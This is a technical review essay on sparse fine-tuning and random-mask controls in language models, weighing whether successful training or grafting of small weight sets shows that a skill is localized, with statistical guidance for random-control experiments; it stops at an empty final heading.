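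Xu and Zhang prove a related result about distance. When the training data contain noise, the expected squared length of the solution is at least the noise variance times the sum of 1/λᵢ. If every eigenvalue is multiplied by p, this lower bound on the length grows by a factor of 1/√p, which is again √(D/k).

The theorem's error term grows with √D, while the eigenvalues typically grow with D. For 13 billion features and 1,000 examples, the error exceeds the largest possible masked eigenvalue when fewer than about 10 million weights are trainable, a density of 0.08%. The sparsest masks in the experiments are well below this density. Measurements on the OPT models show that the curvature keeps falling at those densities, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this.

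### What if the important directions depend on few weights?

The calculation for masks assumes that the important directions are spread evenly over the weights. If they aren't, a mask can leave out all the weights that a condition depends on, as some masks do in the six-weight model.

Suppose one of the required directions depends on only m weights. A mask of density p misses all of them with probability (1 − p)ᵐ. At a density of 1%, that probability is 37% if m is 100 and 0.7% if m is 500. At 0.01%, the same probabilities apply when m is 10,000 and 50,000. If all 20 of the 1% masks that Adewuyi and colleagues drew succeeded, we can be fairly confident that the chance of a miss is below 14%. Each direction the task requires must then involve at least about 200 weights.

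Adewuyi and colleagues explain their own results with a similar argument based on Fisher information:

1. Each update in reinforcement learning changes the model's output probabilities only slightly. For an update Δ, the size of this change, the KL divergence, is about ½ΔᵀFΔ, where F is the Fisher matrix.
2. F has r large eigenvalues, and the others are very small. Only movement along the r corresponding directions changes the output noticeably.
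3. These directions spread evenly over the weights. No entry in any of them is larger than μ/√D, where μ is a constant.
4. A random set of more than r weights can therefore imitate almost any useful update, and many different sets can do so equally well.

The third step is an assumption. Adewuyi and colleagues consider it plausible for large networks but difficult to verify rigorously, and they did not measure it. Gradients were far from even in the adapters that Sehanobish and Lovering studied. Random masks could still work, because most of the squared gradient in those adapters lay outside the top-scoring 0.05% of entries.

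For the second step, they saved the gradient at each of 150 steps of training the instruction-tuned 0.5-billion-weight Qwen on Alphabet Sort, and found that the gradients had an effective rank of about 44. But 150 gradients can't span more than 150 directions, so this method couldn't have found a rank above 150. Each gradient also averages over a large batch of answers, which suppresses whatever the answers don't have in common. They also didn't test the mathematics tasks, where the poor alignment under GRPO suggests that gradients may share fewer directions.

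The proof that the remaining directions don't matter also contains a mistake. It assumes that the largest remaining eigenvalue is no greater than their average, which is true only if they are all equal. The correct upper bound is their sum, which is hundreds of millions of times larger than the average, so the proof doesn't establish that those directions are negligible.

Even if the rank is 44, it doesn't explain why masks fail at a density of 0.01%. In the 0.5-billion-weight model, that density leaves 49,000 trainable weights, more than 1,100 times the rank. Adewuyi and colleagues say that the number of weights needed should grow in proportion to r log r, where r is the rank, and that this is consistent with their threshold. For r = 44, r log r is about 170, so the constant of proportionality, which hasn't been measured, would have to be about 300 or more. An uneven spread could make the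 constant this large.

Small side effects could also raise the requirement. In the example with ten steep directions, the gentle ones doubled the number of random directions needed. The same formula gives the amount of neglected curvature needed to raise the threshold from 44 to 49,000. If the 44 directions are equally steep, masks behave like random slices, and training must remove 90% of the excess loss, the neglected directions would need more than 120 times as much total curvature as the 44. That much curvature would contradict the assumption of low rank, although 150 averaged gradients might not have revealed it.

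Unstable training is another candidate. The rank of the gradients can't tell us which of these causes sets the limit.

### Does a small set of weights cover too little?

Subramanian and colleagues argue that fine-tuning any small set of individual weights will do worse than LoRA. They start from the finding that fine-tuning can succeed in a subspace with few dimensions. They prove that if this subspace has a random orientation, training k of the model's D weights captures on average a fraction k/D of it, whichever weights one selects. For 8,192 weights in OLMo-1B, this is 0.00064%.

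The proposition is correct, but it applies equally to dense random directions. A random subspace with k dimensions also captures k/D of any given subspace on average. RoBERTa-large reached 90% of its full score on MRPC with roughly 200 random directions, which capture about 0.00006% of a given subspace, less than a tenth of the share in OLMo-1B. Low coverage therefore doesn't rule out good results, since the low intrinsic dimensions that Subramanian and colleagues base their argument on could not exist if it did.

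Training can reach the low-loss region without covering the whole useful subspace, just as a line at a shallow angle to a wall still meets it if the line is long enough. In the six-weight model, a mask that frees one weight in each half covers only a third of the two important directions, but training through it meets both conditions exactly.

If there were only one acceptable solution, how close training could get to it would depend on the share of dimensions it could use. Cheng and colleagues calculate that a random slice with d of the network's D dimensions typically comes no closer to a fixed point at distance L than L√(1 − d/D). With 1% of the dimensions, the closest approach is still 99.5% of the original distance. Training can avoid this problem because it doesn't have to find the same solution as full fine-tuning.

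A mask that covers fewer of the important directions needs a longer update. If it covers k/D of them, its update must be √(D/k) times as long as the smallest full update. That longer update is also spread over fewer weights, so each weight must move about D/k times as far. Subramanian and colleagues trained 4,096 random weights in OLMo-1B, so each would have to move about 312,500 times as far. Their learning rate of 0.0001 was probably too low for that, which may partly explain why training the random weights brought only a small gain.

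### Guessing without training

Searching along a random slice of the weight space can find good solutions even when random guessing would almost never hit one. Similarly, a random line through a room almost always meets a wall with no thickness, even though a random point almost never lies on it. Guessing works only if good solutions fill a reasonable share of the space around the pretrained weights.

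Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, measured this share. They added independent random noise to every weight of a pretrained model, with a standard deviation of 0.005, and tested the result without any training. Their measure, solution density, is

δ(m) = probability that the perturbed model scores at least m above the original.

The tests used instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion weights. For every reported margin m, the density rose with model size. For some tasks, most perturbations raised accuracy.

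The noise was large compared with the changes that training makes. In Adewuyi and colleagues' experiments, full reinforcement learning could move a weight by at most about 0.0001, or a fiftieth of the typical perturbation. If a model still works after noise this large is added to every weight, most directions around it must be very flat, as the slice argument requires.

Gan and Isola turned the guesses into a method called RandOpt. It tests thousands of perturbed models on a small set of training problems, keeps the best (usually 50), and chooses each answer by a vote among them. With the same training compute, it mostly matched or outperformed standard methods, including GRPO, in models of up to 8 billion weights.

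The comparison gives RandOpt an advantage, because it takes a vote of 50 answers per question while the main GRPO results use only one. On Countdown, a puzzle about reaching a target number by arithmetic, GRPO and two other methods reached about 79% with Olmo-3-7B-Instruct when they also voted. In a separate run with 2,000 guesses, RandOpt reached 70%. RandOpt was much less effective when it kept only the best perturbed model.

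Much of the improvement also came from formatting. In Gan and Isola's breakdown of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct's results on GSM8K, where RandOpt reached 86.7%, fixing the format of answers that were already right added 19.0 points, and correctly answering questions that the original model had got wrong added 12.3. These figures imply that the original model scored about 56%, but a different table in the same paper lists its score as 79.8%. The strictness of the answer checker clearly has a large effect on the room for improvement.

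Gan and Isola compared 500 perturbations on seven tasks, including mathematics, programming, story writing and chemistry, and found that the perturbed models were specialists. The perturbations that helped most with one task often hurt others, and their rankings on different tasks agreed less in larger models. Pretraining on varied data seems to create this variety. In a small network that predicted the next value of a curve, random perturbations produced useful alternatives after pretraining on many types of curve. When the network was pretrained only on straight lines, it already predicted lines almost perfectly, so perturbations had little to improve.

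*Neural Thickets* doesn't settle why good perturbations are so common. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) proposes that each behaviour has a region of weight space in which the model displays it. The paper repeats the search on GSM8K and then on nine other behaviours, with 300 perturbations at several noise levels, and concludes that random guesses are more likely to find solutions when this region is wider.

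The high density of improvements doesn't mean that random guesses reach the same solutions as training. A random perturbation moves the model only about 0.005 along any fixed direction, however many weights the model has. If an improvement required the right sign along 44 independent directions, only about one guess in 18 trillion would work. The common improvements must therefore depend on a few directions at most, or on many alternative ones. Fixing the format of an answer could be one such change.

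The gap between guessing and training is clearest in small models. RandOpt improved a Qwen model with 0.5 billion weights only slightly, and a version of GPT-2 with 0.1 billion not at all. But Adewuyi and colleagues matched full training in 0.5-billion-weight Qwen models by training a random 1% of the weights. Gradient descent can therefore find good solutions in almost any random subset of the weights, even when they are too rare to find by guessing.

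## If almost any small set works, what can a sparse result say about where a skill is?

If gradient descent can find a good solution in almost any random subset of the weights, then finding one in a particular subset is weak evidence that the skill is located there. The more often random subsets pass the same test, the weaker the evidence. Random subsets often pass when the test is whether training them works, but they fail badly when the test is grafting, so grafting provides the strongest evidence for localization.

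### A skill in fewer than 8,500 weights

Panigrahi and colleagues wanted to find where ordinary fine-tuning had put a new skill, without retraining the model's weights. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base on 13 classification tasks, with up to 4,096 examples per class in most experiments. They froze the word embeddings, which left about 85 million trainable weights.

They then searched for a region to graft, starting from the 0.001% of weights that fine-tuning had changed most. Each weight had a setting between 0 (keep the pretrained value) and 1 (copy the fine-tuned value). They adjusted these settings with 100 steps of gradient descent to lower the grafted model's loss on the task. Such a short search changes few settings, so the final region contained at most 0.01% of the weights.

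The table compares this region with two others of the same size, one chosen by Fisher score and one at random. The scores are accuracy in percent, except for QQP, which uses F1, a measure that combines precision and recall. The AG News task is to sort news articles by topic.

| Model | SST-2 | AG News | QNLI | QQP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 92.3 | 92.7 | 88.0 | 79.6 |
| Graft, learned region, 0.01% | 92.4 | 91.1 | 84.7 | 76.3 |
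| Graft, highest Fisher scores, 0.01% | 90.8 | 80.3 | 65.1 | 57.0 |
| Graft, random region, 0.01% | 77.8 | 65.8 | 50.7 | 51.6 |
| Graft, random region, 1% | 78.7 | 67.8 | 50.7 | 51.8 |
| Learned region, retrained, 0.01% | 92.2 | 91.2 | 87.4 | 78.1 |

A random graft of 0.01% changes the model so little that its score is a good estimate of the model's score before fine-tuning. Measured from that baseline, the learned region recovers at least 88% of the gain from fine-tuning on each of the four tasks. The share of the gain recovered is a stricter measure than keeping 95% of the accuracy. Even a random region 100 times as large recovers almost none of the gain.

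In another experiment, Panigrahi and colleagues trained one model on eight tasks at once and searched for a separate region for each task. The regions barely overlapped, though those of similar tasks overlapped a little more. Grafting one task's region into the original model helped with that task and a few related ones, but not with the others. When they grafted the regions of several tasks together, the model kept about 70% of the accuracy gain on those tasks. *Double-Scoring* (2026) similarly reports that when masks select parts of a frozen network, the masks for related tasks often share many of their active weights.

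How much the regions overlap depends partly on where the search starts. When Panigrahi and colleagues started every task's search from the same set of weights instead of an empty set, the regions overlapped more, but each still helped mainly its own task and related ones. So one task can have more than one working region.

They also used the regions to stop a model from forgetting. After ordinary training on QNLI and then on two other tasks, accuracy on QNLI was 67.5%. With a separate region for each task, it was 86.5%. But this method never lets a later task change an earlier task's region, and it tests QNLI with only the QNLI region in place, so later training can't lower QNLI accuracy. Any sets of weights that don't overlap would give the same protection, which means this result is not evidence about where the skill is.

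### The argument from random sets

The argument against localization concerns a skill that a model acquires by training a chosen set of weights, S:

1. Training only the weights in S gives the model the skill.
2. Training only a random set of the same size gives the model the skill with probability q, and q is close to 1.
3. If S had no special connection with the skill, it would succeed about as often as a random set.
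4. So S would probably have succeeded with or without a special connection.
5. A result that is about equally likely either way is hardly evidence for one of them.

So the success of S does not show that the skill is located in S. The skill could still be there, but finding out would take a different kind of evidence.

Bayes' rule puts a number on the fourth and fifth steps. The odds that S is special, after we see it succeed, are the earlier odds multiplied by

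P(success if S is special) / P(success if S is not special).

The numerator of this fraction is at most 1, and by premise 3 the denominator is about q, so success can raise the odds by a factor of at most 1/q. The last column of the table shows the effect on a prior probability of 10% that S is special.

| Success rate of random sets (q) | Largest factor (1/q) | A 10% chance becomes at most |
|---|---|---|
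| 0.95 | 1.05 | 10.5% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 18% |
| 0.05 | 20 | 69% |

If all 20 of the 1% masks that Adewuyi and colleagues trained succeeded, q is probably at least 0.86 and the factor at most about 1.16. They go further and conclude that the tiny overlap between successful masks rules out a single privileged subnetwork, which is right for learning the task. Mukherjee and colleagues' finding that training one particular subnetwork reproduces full reinforcement learning is therefore weak evidence that the skill needs that subnetwork, at least in the small models where random masks worked.

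The limit of 1/q depends on premise 3, which can be wrong in either direction. A selection rule may pick weights that are easy to train on any task. Such a set would succeed more often than a random one even if it had no special role in the skill, so its success would be weaker evidence of where the skill is. A rule can also pick weights that are hard to train, as with the critical weights in OLMo-1B, and success with those would be stronger evidence.

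The value of q also depends on what counts as success. After instruction tuning on Alpaca, sets chosen by gradient scores beat random sets by less than a point. If success means coming within two points of full training, both kinds of set succeed and the factor is close to 1. If it means scoring at least as high as the chosen set, it may be that few random sets succeed, and the factor could be large. But that would only show that the chosen set is slightly better, which is a much weaker claim than that the skill is located there.

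A small q doesn't make a set unique either. There are so many ways to choose 8,500 weights from 85 million that an enormous number of sets could work even if only one in a million did.

### Editing attention heads

The closest published version of this argument concerns a model's internal signals, not its weights. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, re-examined a method for making a model more truthful. The method finds the attention heads, the parallel units of an attention layer, whose outputs differ most clearly between true and false answers. It adds a fixed vector to the outputs of the 16 best heads, out of 1,024 in the model, Alpaca-7B.

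With the method's own way of computing the vector, the 16 heads did far better than 16 random groups of the same size (p ≈ 10⁻⁸). Wang and Veitch then trained the best possible edit for each group instead, using pairs of truthful and untruthful answers. The random groups often did as well as the chosen one, and both came close to an edit of all the heads. The original comparison had therefore measured how well each group worked with one way of computing the edit, not the best result each group could achieve.

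Sixteen heads might give training a lot of freedom, so they repeated the test with one head at a time. Of 24 heads drawn at random, 5 worked as well as the full edit, and none of the 5 was among those that best separated true answers from false ones. That puts q at about 0.21, so the success of a single chosen head favours "this head is special" by a factor of at most 4.8. With only 24 draws, q could plausibly be anywhere from 0.07 to 0.42, which puts the maximum factor between 2.4 and 14.

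This is moderate evidence that successful heads are unusual. But if the same rate holds for the whole model, more than 200 heads would work equally well, so we couldn't say that truthfulness is located in any one of them.

The single-head edits are broader than they sound. Each one changes the signal that a single head sends onward, but its strength depends on a weighted sum of the outputs of all 32 heads in the layer, so the edit can use information from the other heads. The experiment also covers only one behaviour in one model, and the originally chosen heads kept a slight advantage on multiple-choice questions.

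Wang and Veitch point out that "localized" can mean very different things. In the weakest sense, an edit at some place can change the behaviour, which any successful edit shows. In the strongest sense, the place is unique or at least necessary. Someone who wants to monitor a model's truthfulness by watching a few heads needs the strong sense, because otherwise a change elsewhere could alter the behaviour unnoticed. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) warned that a successful edit does not by itself show that the edited component was necessary or the best one to edit.

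### Training a set and grafting it are different tests

A defender of the graft result can reply that premise 2 is about training random sets, whereas Panigrahi and colleagues tested sets by grafting them. The random sets they grafted failed, so q is close to zero for their test, and 1/q could be very large.

The reply is correct, but random grafts fail as much because of the size of the changes as because of their location. A random 0.01% of the weights accounts for about 0.01% of the squared length of the update. Training can make up for the missing changes by enlarging the remaining ones, but grafting copies them at their original size.

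*Language Models are Super Mario* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2023, not the team that discovered super weights) introduced DARE, a method that provides a test halfway between the two. DARE discards a random share of the changes from fine-tuning and multiplies the rest by a constant, with no further training. If k of D changes remain, the constant is D/k. By the earlier calculation, each weight also has to move about D/k times as far when only k weights are trainable.

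In the six-weight model, a graft of weights 2 and 5 closes only a third of each gap. Multiplying the two changes by 6/2 = 3 closes both gaps. But if the random draw keeps weights 1 and 2, multiplying their changes by 3 raises the first sum by 2 when the gap was only 1, and leaves the second sum unchanged. Scaling the changes this way gives the right result on average, but a single draw can be far off. Training weights 1 and 2 instead could at least have corrected the first sum.

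Deng, Zhao and colleagues (2024) showed in *DARE the Extreme* that these errors cause random grafts to fail at low densities. They kept a random 1% of the changes and compared the standard factor of 100 with smaller factors tuned to each model. The last column of the table gives the best result from their four tuning methods. CoLA scores are correlations multiplied by 100, and the others are accuracies.

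| Model and task | All changes | Random 1%, enlarged 100 times | Random 1%, tuned factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, SST-2 | 92.1 | 51.8 | 90.4 |
| RoBERTa, CoLA | 62.1 | 7.7 | 58.4 |
| WizardMath-7B, GSM8K | 54.9 | 0.0 | 35.6 |
| MetaMath-7B, GSM8K | 65.5 | 0.0 | 34.9 |
| Abel-7B, GSM8K | 58.3 | 0.0 | 21.3 |

With a tuned factor, a random graft comes close to the full model on simple classification. For BERT, the best single factor was about 30 on SST-2 and 55 on CoLA, well below the standard 100, because a smaller factor amplifies the errors less. Penalizing large changes during fine-tuning also helped. With that penalty, RoBERTa scored about 92% on SST-2 from a random 1% of its changes, even with the standard factor.

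So a random graft's failure doesn't show that the skill lay elsewhere. Panigrahi and colleagues did not enlarge their 1% random grafts, which reached only 78.7% on SST-2. But their learned regions are 100 times sparser than the random grafts in the table, and nobody has shown that enlarging a random 0.01% graft would work. The mathematics models also recovered only a third to two thirds of their accuracy. At very low densities, or on harder tasks, a learned region may still do something that a random one can't.

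The search for a region may itself add something to the model. It uses the task's labels, so it is a form of training that adjusts the choice of region instead of the weights. Specifying 8,500 weights out of 85 million takes about 125,000 bits, far more than the 8,192 bits in the labels of a two-way task with 4,096 examples per class. In *Double-Scoring*, networks with all their weights frozen perform tasks through masks alone. A search could therefore put together a working combination of changes that did not act as a unit in the fine-tuned model.

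The learned grafts behave much like the models they came from. On QNLI, the graft and the fully fine-tuned model gave the same answer to 88.9% of the questions. If their mistakes were independent, they would agree on about 76%. Some of this agreement would arise anyway, because two models often fail on the same hard questions, but the agreement suggests that the graft captures part of what fine-tuning did.

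### Would another training run put the skill in the same place?

Even a perfect graft describes only one fine-tuned model. Panigrahi and colleagues write that regions found from different training sets for the same task overlap strongly, which suggests some stability. But they give no figures for this, and they kept the random seed for fine-tuning fixed, so their runs differed less than independent runs would.

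The sparse regions depended on the optimizer. Panigrahi and colleagues used plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) in their main experiments. When they fine-tuned on a single task with AdamW instead, they reached similar accuracy but found no sparse region that worked well. After they added a small penalty on the total movement of the weights, they found such regions again.

Differences in how the optimizers move weights probably explain much of this. SGD moves each weight in proportion to its slope, so a few weights with steep slopes can account for most of the change, while AdamW moves all weights by similar amounts. This explanation is incomplete because a model trained with AdamW on eight tasks at once contained working sparse regions without any penalty. Still, two models with about the same skill can differ in whether the skill has a compact location.

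*On the creation of narrow AI* (2025) found something similar in a small artificial network that had learned several simple subtasks and two tasks that combined them. Its connections were dense and had no obvious structure, but further training with a penalty made them sparse. In both cases, the compact structure depended on how the researchers trained the network.

Sehanobish and Lovering use a knockout test to study a related question, whether a trained model depends on particular changes. They remove a trained adapter's entries in order of score, highest first, and compare the accuracy with that after removing the same number at random. The table shows the largest difference in percentage points.

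| Model and task | Gain from the whole adapter | Largest gap, Fisher order | Largest gap, mean-gradient order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, MATH | 13.4 | 7.2 | 2.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, GSM8K | 9.8 | 5.0 | 4.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH | 21.6 | 12.2 | 7.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM8K | 5.7 | 2.5 | 2.4 |

In every row, the Fisher gap is between 44% and 56% of what the adapter had added, so the high-scoring entries contribute more than their share. But each gap is the largest found at any share of removed entries, and the 7.8-point gap appeared only after three quarters of the entries were removed, which is too large a set to count as a location.

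A knockout also doesn't show that the next model will need the same entries. In Subramanian and colleagues' experiment, a new adapter did just as well without the 1,000 positions that the first one had changed most.

### The location of a change and the location of a skill

Many different sets of weights could work because training any one of them activates the same internal mechanism. That mechanism might be in a specific part of the network even if the weight changes that activate it could be made almost anywhere, so the success of random sets doesn't show that a skill has no location.

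Suppose the six-weight model has a skill when its first three weights add up to 4. Training can achieve this by raising any one of them, so the location of the change is arbitrary. But the skill still depends on all three of those weights and not on the other three. It would therefore be wrong to conclude that the skill is only in the weight that changed, or that it has no location because many different changes work.

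Adewuyi and colleagues explain the success of their masks in this way, with different masks allowing movement along the same few important directions. If they are right, training with different masks changes different weights but has nearly the same effect on the model's behaviour. The theory assumes that each of these shared directions spreads over the whole network. The success of many masks therefore doesn't tell us whether the mechanism they influence is compact or diffuse.

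The evidence that fine-tuning mostly steers existing abilities is suggestive but indirect. Yu and colleagues could discard 90% of the changes from fine-tuning with little loss. When they instead deleted 10% of the fine-tuned model's weights, WizardMath-13B's GSM8K accuracy fell from 64.2% to 0.4%. They conclude that the knowledge was already in the pretrained model and that fine-tuning unlocked it. But deletions of the same size also ruined instruction following, so they may have broken the model in general, which would also have removed a skill that fine-tuning had taught from scratch.

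The distinction limits the localization claim just as much. Panigrahi and colleagues found a compact set of changes that turns the skill on, and they describe the region containing those changes as the skill's location. Most of the changes are in the attention value matrices, the first feed-forward matrix and the normalization weights, and for most tasks they are concentrated in the middle layers. The grafted model still uses the other 99.99% of its pretrained weights to process the sentence and produce an answer. The region may switch on abilities elsewhere in the network, much as small changes in early layers have their largest effect on predictions in late ones.

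Finding the mechanism would require tests on the finished model's internal signals. For example, researchers could disable the same component in several models trained with different masks. If the skill disappeared from every model while other abilities remained, the component would be a good candidate for a shared location of the skill.

### What a chosen set's success means when random sets fail

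Sehanobish and Lovering found in their GRPO experiments on base models that random sets do not always work. For sets of that size and that training method, q is small, so the chosen sets' success is strong evidence that they are special in some way.

These weights may be special because training can use them easily. Suppose the first condition of the six-weight model multiplies weight 1 by 10, and the total is again short by 1. Weight 1 then has to rise by only 0.1, while weight 2 has to rise by 1. In a run of 200 steps of 0.001 each, training weight 1 alone meets the condition, but training weight 2 alone gets only a fifth of the way. A longer run would work with either weight. The short run shows that changing weight 1 has a larger effect on the total, but the condition depends on both weights.

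The adapters fit this description. When Sehanobish and Lovering compared predicted tokens before and after GRPO, training random entries had hardly changed the predictions, even though those entries had moved about as far overall as the chosen ones. The chosen entries changed the predictions more for the same movement than either random entries or full LoRA. This is consistent with high leverage, but it doesn't show whether those entries have anything to do with mathematics in particular.

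They also compared the entries that their mean-gradient score selected in Qwen2.5-1.5B for three sets of mathematics problems. Any two selections of 10,000 entries shared about 30% of their entries, compared with 0.05% expected by chance. This could mean that mathematical skill has a stable place in the model, or equally that the same high-leverage entries score well on any text. Comparing these selections with ones for cooking recipes or legal documents would help to decide, but all three datasets were mathematical.

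Grafting doesn't train the weights any further, so ease of training can't directly explain why a learned region works. It may do so indirectly, because SGD moves weights with large gradients furthest, and the search for a region starts with the weights that moved furthest. Changing those weights could have the most effect whatever the task.

The eight-task experiment is the best evidence that the regions are not only collections of high-leverage weights. If they were, the searches for different tasks should have selected many of the same weights, and grafting one region should have helped with most tasks. Instead the regions barely overlapped, and each helped mainly with its own task and similar ones. The fine-tuned values all came from a single model, so only the choice of weights differed. Each search did use its own task's labels, which would produce some specialization anyway. Even so,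 this selectivity is better evidence about function than one region's success on one task.

### Equal scores may hide different skills

The random-set argument assumes that two models with the same benchmark score have learned the same skill, but they may have learned different rules that happen to give the same answers on the test questions.

For example, Panigrahi and colleagues trained models on QNLI in several ways and measured calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. They also tested the models on a task they had not trained them on, SNLI, which involves judging whether one statement follows from another or contradicts it. All the numbers are percentages.

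| Model trained on QNLI | Share of weights changed | QNLI accuracy | Calibration error | SNLI accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 100% | 88.0 | 10.2 | 62.1 |
| Biases only | 0.1% | 87.8 | 8.1 | 57.4 |
| Learned region, retrained | 0.01% | 87.4 | 2.0 | 66.4 |
| Learned region, grafted | 0.01% | 84.7 | 1.0 | 80.1 |

The first three models score within 0.6 points of one another on QNLI, but calibration error is less than a quarter as large for the retrained region as for the biases. Their SNLI scores also differ, but that gap is uncertain because the standard deviations for the biases and the retrained region are 7 to 8 points.

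The last two rows are more striking because both models use a learned region of the same size. The graft scores 13.7 points higher on SNLI than the retrained version, though it is less accurate on QNLI. Panigrahi and colleagues take this better transfer as a sign that the graft captures the core of the skill. But if the same region can hold values that generalize well or badly, knowing the region is not enough to know what the model has learned.

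They interpret the low calibration error after retraining as evidence that the region suits the task especially well. But a region this small can't fit the training examples perfectly, and that alone might keep a model from becoming overconfident. Grafts were also better calibrated than LoRA and other adapters of similar size, so the number of weights is probably not the whole explanation. However, they did not retrain a random region of 8,500 weights, which might have been just as well calibrated.

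No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have compared the behaviour or internal workings of models trained successfully through different random masks. Adewuyi and colleagues report task scores and mask overlap, but not whether the models solve the same problems, make the same mistakes or transfer equally well to new tasks. Their 20 masks would suit such a comparison because the runs differed only in their masks.

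The result could change the numbers in the argument considerably. Suppose 19 of 20 random masks match full training on the benchmark, but only one of them also makes the same mistakes and transfers equally well. For the benchmark score alone, q is 0.95, and a chosen set's success is almost no evidence about where the skill is. If the skill must also include the same mistakes and equal transfer, q is 0.05, and success on all three would multiply the odds that a chosen set is special by up to 20.

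## What must a random control match?

Comparing a chosen set of weights with a random set helps locate a skill only if the two training runs are otherwise the same. In practice, they often differ in other ways, such as how well the learning rate suits each set, and any of these differences can make the random set look better or worse than it is.

### The same number and kind of parameters

The two sets should contain the same number of trained weights, which is easy to get wrong when researchers count larger units instead. Chen and colleagues trained 800 whole matrices of Mistral-7B, where one feed-forward matrix has 112 times as many weights as the query matrix of one attention head. A random draw with three more feed-forward matrices than the circuit would have had about 176 million more weights. They avoided this by giving both sets the same ratio of attention to feed-forward matrices.

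A random control must match the chosen parameters in function as well as number. Changing one entry of LoRA's matrix B shifts a whole row of weights, so chosen entries of B should be compared with random entries of B, not with random weights of the original model.

The comparison can also fail if both runs train parameters outside the masks. In *Language Unalignability* (2026), models learn to translate Yami, an indigenous language of Taiwan, through LoRA adapters. The masks for chosen and random neurons apply only to the feed-forward adapters, while the attention adapters train in full in both runs. If the two runs performed equally well, the attention adapters might have learned the task by themselves. A third run that trained only the attention adapters would show whether they had. Rios and colleagues ran a similar check by training only the classification head, which accounted for most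 of the accuracy on film reviews.

### Two random draws, with and without matched layers

A chosen set of entries usually favours certain layers and matrices. Sehanobish and Lovering drew their random entries uniformly from the whole adapter, so few fell in the value and output matrices, which held most of the highest-scoring entries for Qwen2.5-7B on MATH. Under GRPO, training the chosen entries gave 74.8% on MATH-500, and training the random ones gave 55.2%. The difference could therefore come from training the right entries or just from training the right matrices.

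A second random draw can separate the two. For each matrix in each layer, count the chosen entries and draw the same number at random from that matrix. The total advantage then splits into two parts:

chosen − uniform = (chosen − matched) + (matched − uniform).

If the matched draw scored 74%, nearly all of the advantage would come from the choice of matrices, and the particular entries would hardly matter. If it scored 56%, the entries would matter a great deal. The matched draw alone is not enough, because it uses the same layers as the chosen set and so can't be used to measure any benefit from choosing those layers.

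Researchers can match the random control on further properties, such as the size of the weights. Each match removes a possible explanation for the selected parameters' advantage, for example that large weights are easier to train. Training parameters selected by the same scoring rule, but using unrelated text, would show how much of the advantage comes from choosing parameters that are generally easier to train.

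### A separate search for the learning rate

Sparse masks need much higher learning rates than full training, so each kind of mask needs its own learning-rate search at each density. *Dense Supervision, Sparse Updates* (2026) shows what can happen without one. It studies on-policy distillation, in which a model writes its own answers and learns to match a stronger model's predictions for each token. The researchers trained all the weights, identified those that had changed by more than 0.00001, and restarted training with only those weights trainable. As a control, they trained a random mask of the same density. The table gives each run's peak accuracy in percent.

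| Model and task | Full training | Marked weights | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Qwen, reasoning | 35.52 | 35.10 | 32.92 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, geometry | 55.72 | 54.24 | 52.30 |

The paper concludes that it matters which weights are selected, not only how many. However, every run used the same training configuration as full training, which favours the selected weights because they are the ones that full training moved appreciably with those settings. A random mask of density p contains only about a fraction p of that movement, and by the earlier estimate it needs a learning rate about 1/p times as high. Some or all of the two-point gap could therefore come from the training settings rather than the choice of weights.

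The stopping point matters too, because a comparison at a single early epoch could favor either the random components or the circuit. Chen and colleagues also trained Mistral-7B only to continue repeated patterns. After five epochs, the random components had reached 67% accuracy and the circuit 54%. After seven, the random components were at 33% and the circuit at 67%. After ten, they were almost level at 92% and 89%.

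A fair search uses validation examples to choose the learning rate and the stopping point, and keeps the test set for the final comparison. If the best rate is at the edge of the range, the search needs a wider range. Trying seven rates on each of 20 masks would take 140 runs per density. Trying the seven rates on two masks and then training with 20 new masks at the best rate would take only 34.

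### How many random sets are enough?

Suppose that a random mask of a certain kind succeeds with probability q. The chance that n independent masks all succeed is qⁿ. To find a 95% lower bound on q, set this chance to 5%:

qⁿ = 0.05, so q = 0.05^(1/n).

For 20 successes out of 20, the bound is 0.05^(1/20), or about 0.86. If the true success rate were any lower, a perfect result would happen less than once in 20 experiments. The bound would be 0.78 with 19 successes and 0.72 with 18. The difference matters because Adewuyi and colleagues do not make clear whether all 20 of their masks succeeded.

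When a chosen set beats every random one, the number of random sets limits how small the p-value can be. If the chosen set were no different from another random draw, then with 20 random sets, each of the 21 sets would be equally likely to come first. The chosen set would therefore have a 1/21 chance of coming first by chance, which is the smallest one-sided p-value this comparison can give. If one random set beats the chosen one, the p-value rises to 2/21, or 0.095.

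| Random sets | Lower bound on q if all succeed | Smallest p-value if the chosen set beats them all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.55 | 0.17 |
| 20 | 0.86 | 0.048 |
| 59 | 0.95 | 0.017 |

A single random draw can't show that random sets usually work or that the chosen set is better than random. If the draw succeeds, the true success rate could still be as low as 5%. If the chosen set were no better than random, it would still beat a single draw half the time. Adewuyi and colleagues used five draws when they varied the density, but even if all five succeed, the true success rate could be little more than half.

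These figures assume that the researchers drew the masks independently, decided in advance what counts as success, and tested only one chosen set. If they try two scoring rules and report the better one, the chance that one of the two beats all 20 random sets by luck is 2/22, or 0.09. Reducing this to 0.05 takes 38 random sets. Training one mask repeatedly with different seeds does not help, because it measures the noise in training rather than the differences between masks.

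The p-value also doesn't depend on the size of the lead. If a chosen set beats five random ones by 50 points and the five score within a point of each other, the result is impressive, but the p-value cannot fall below 1/6 with only five random sets. Getting a smaller p-value from the same runs would require an assumption about how random scores vary. Assuming a normal distribution is risky here because masked runs in reinforcement learning sometimes collapse completely.

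### More than one budget

Training random weights can give the same result as training chosen ones simply because so many are trained that any selection works, or so few that none does. A tie at a single number of trainable weights may therefore have nothing to do with where the skill is located. Varying the number is more informative because it shows how many random weights are needed to match the chosen ones.

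For example, when trained with GRPO, Qwen2.5-3B did far better on MATH-500 with 1,000 entries chosen by Fisher score than with 50,000 random ones. In that set-up, random selection needs more than 50 times as many entries to match that result, if it can match it at all. But this measures how efficient the chosen entries are, and the model might still be able to learn the task by training other entries.

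### A matched control for direct edits

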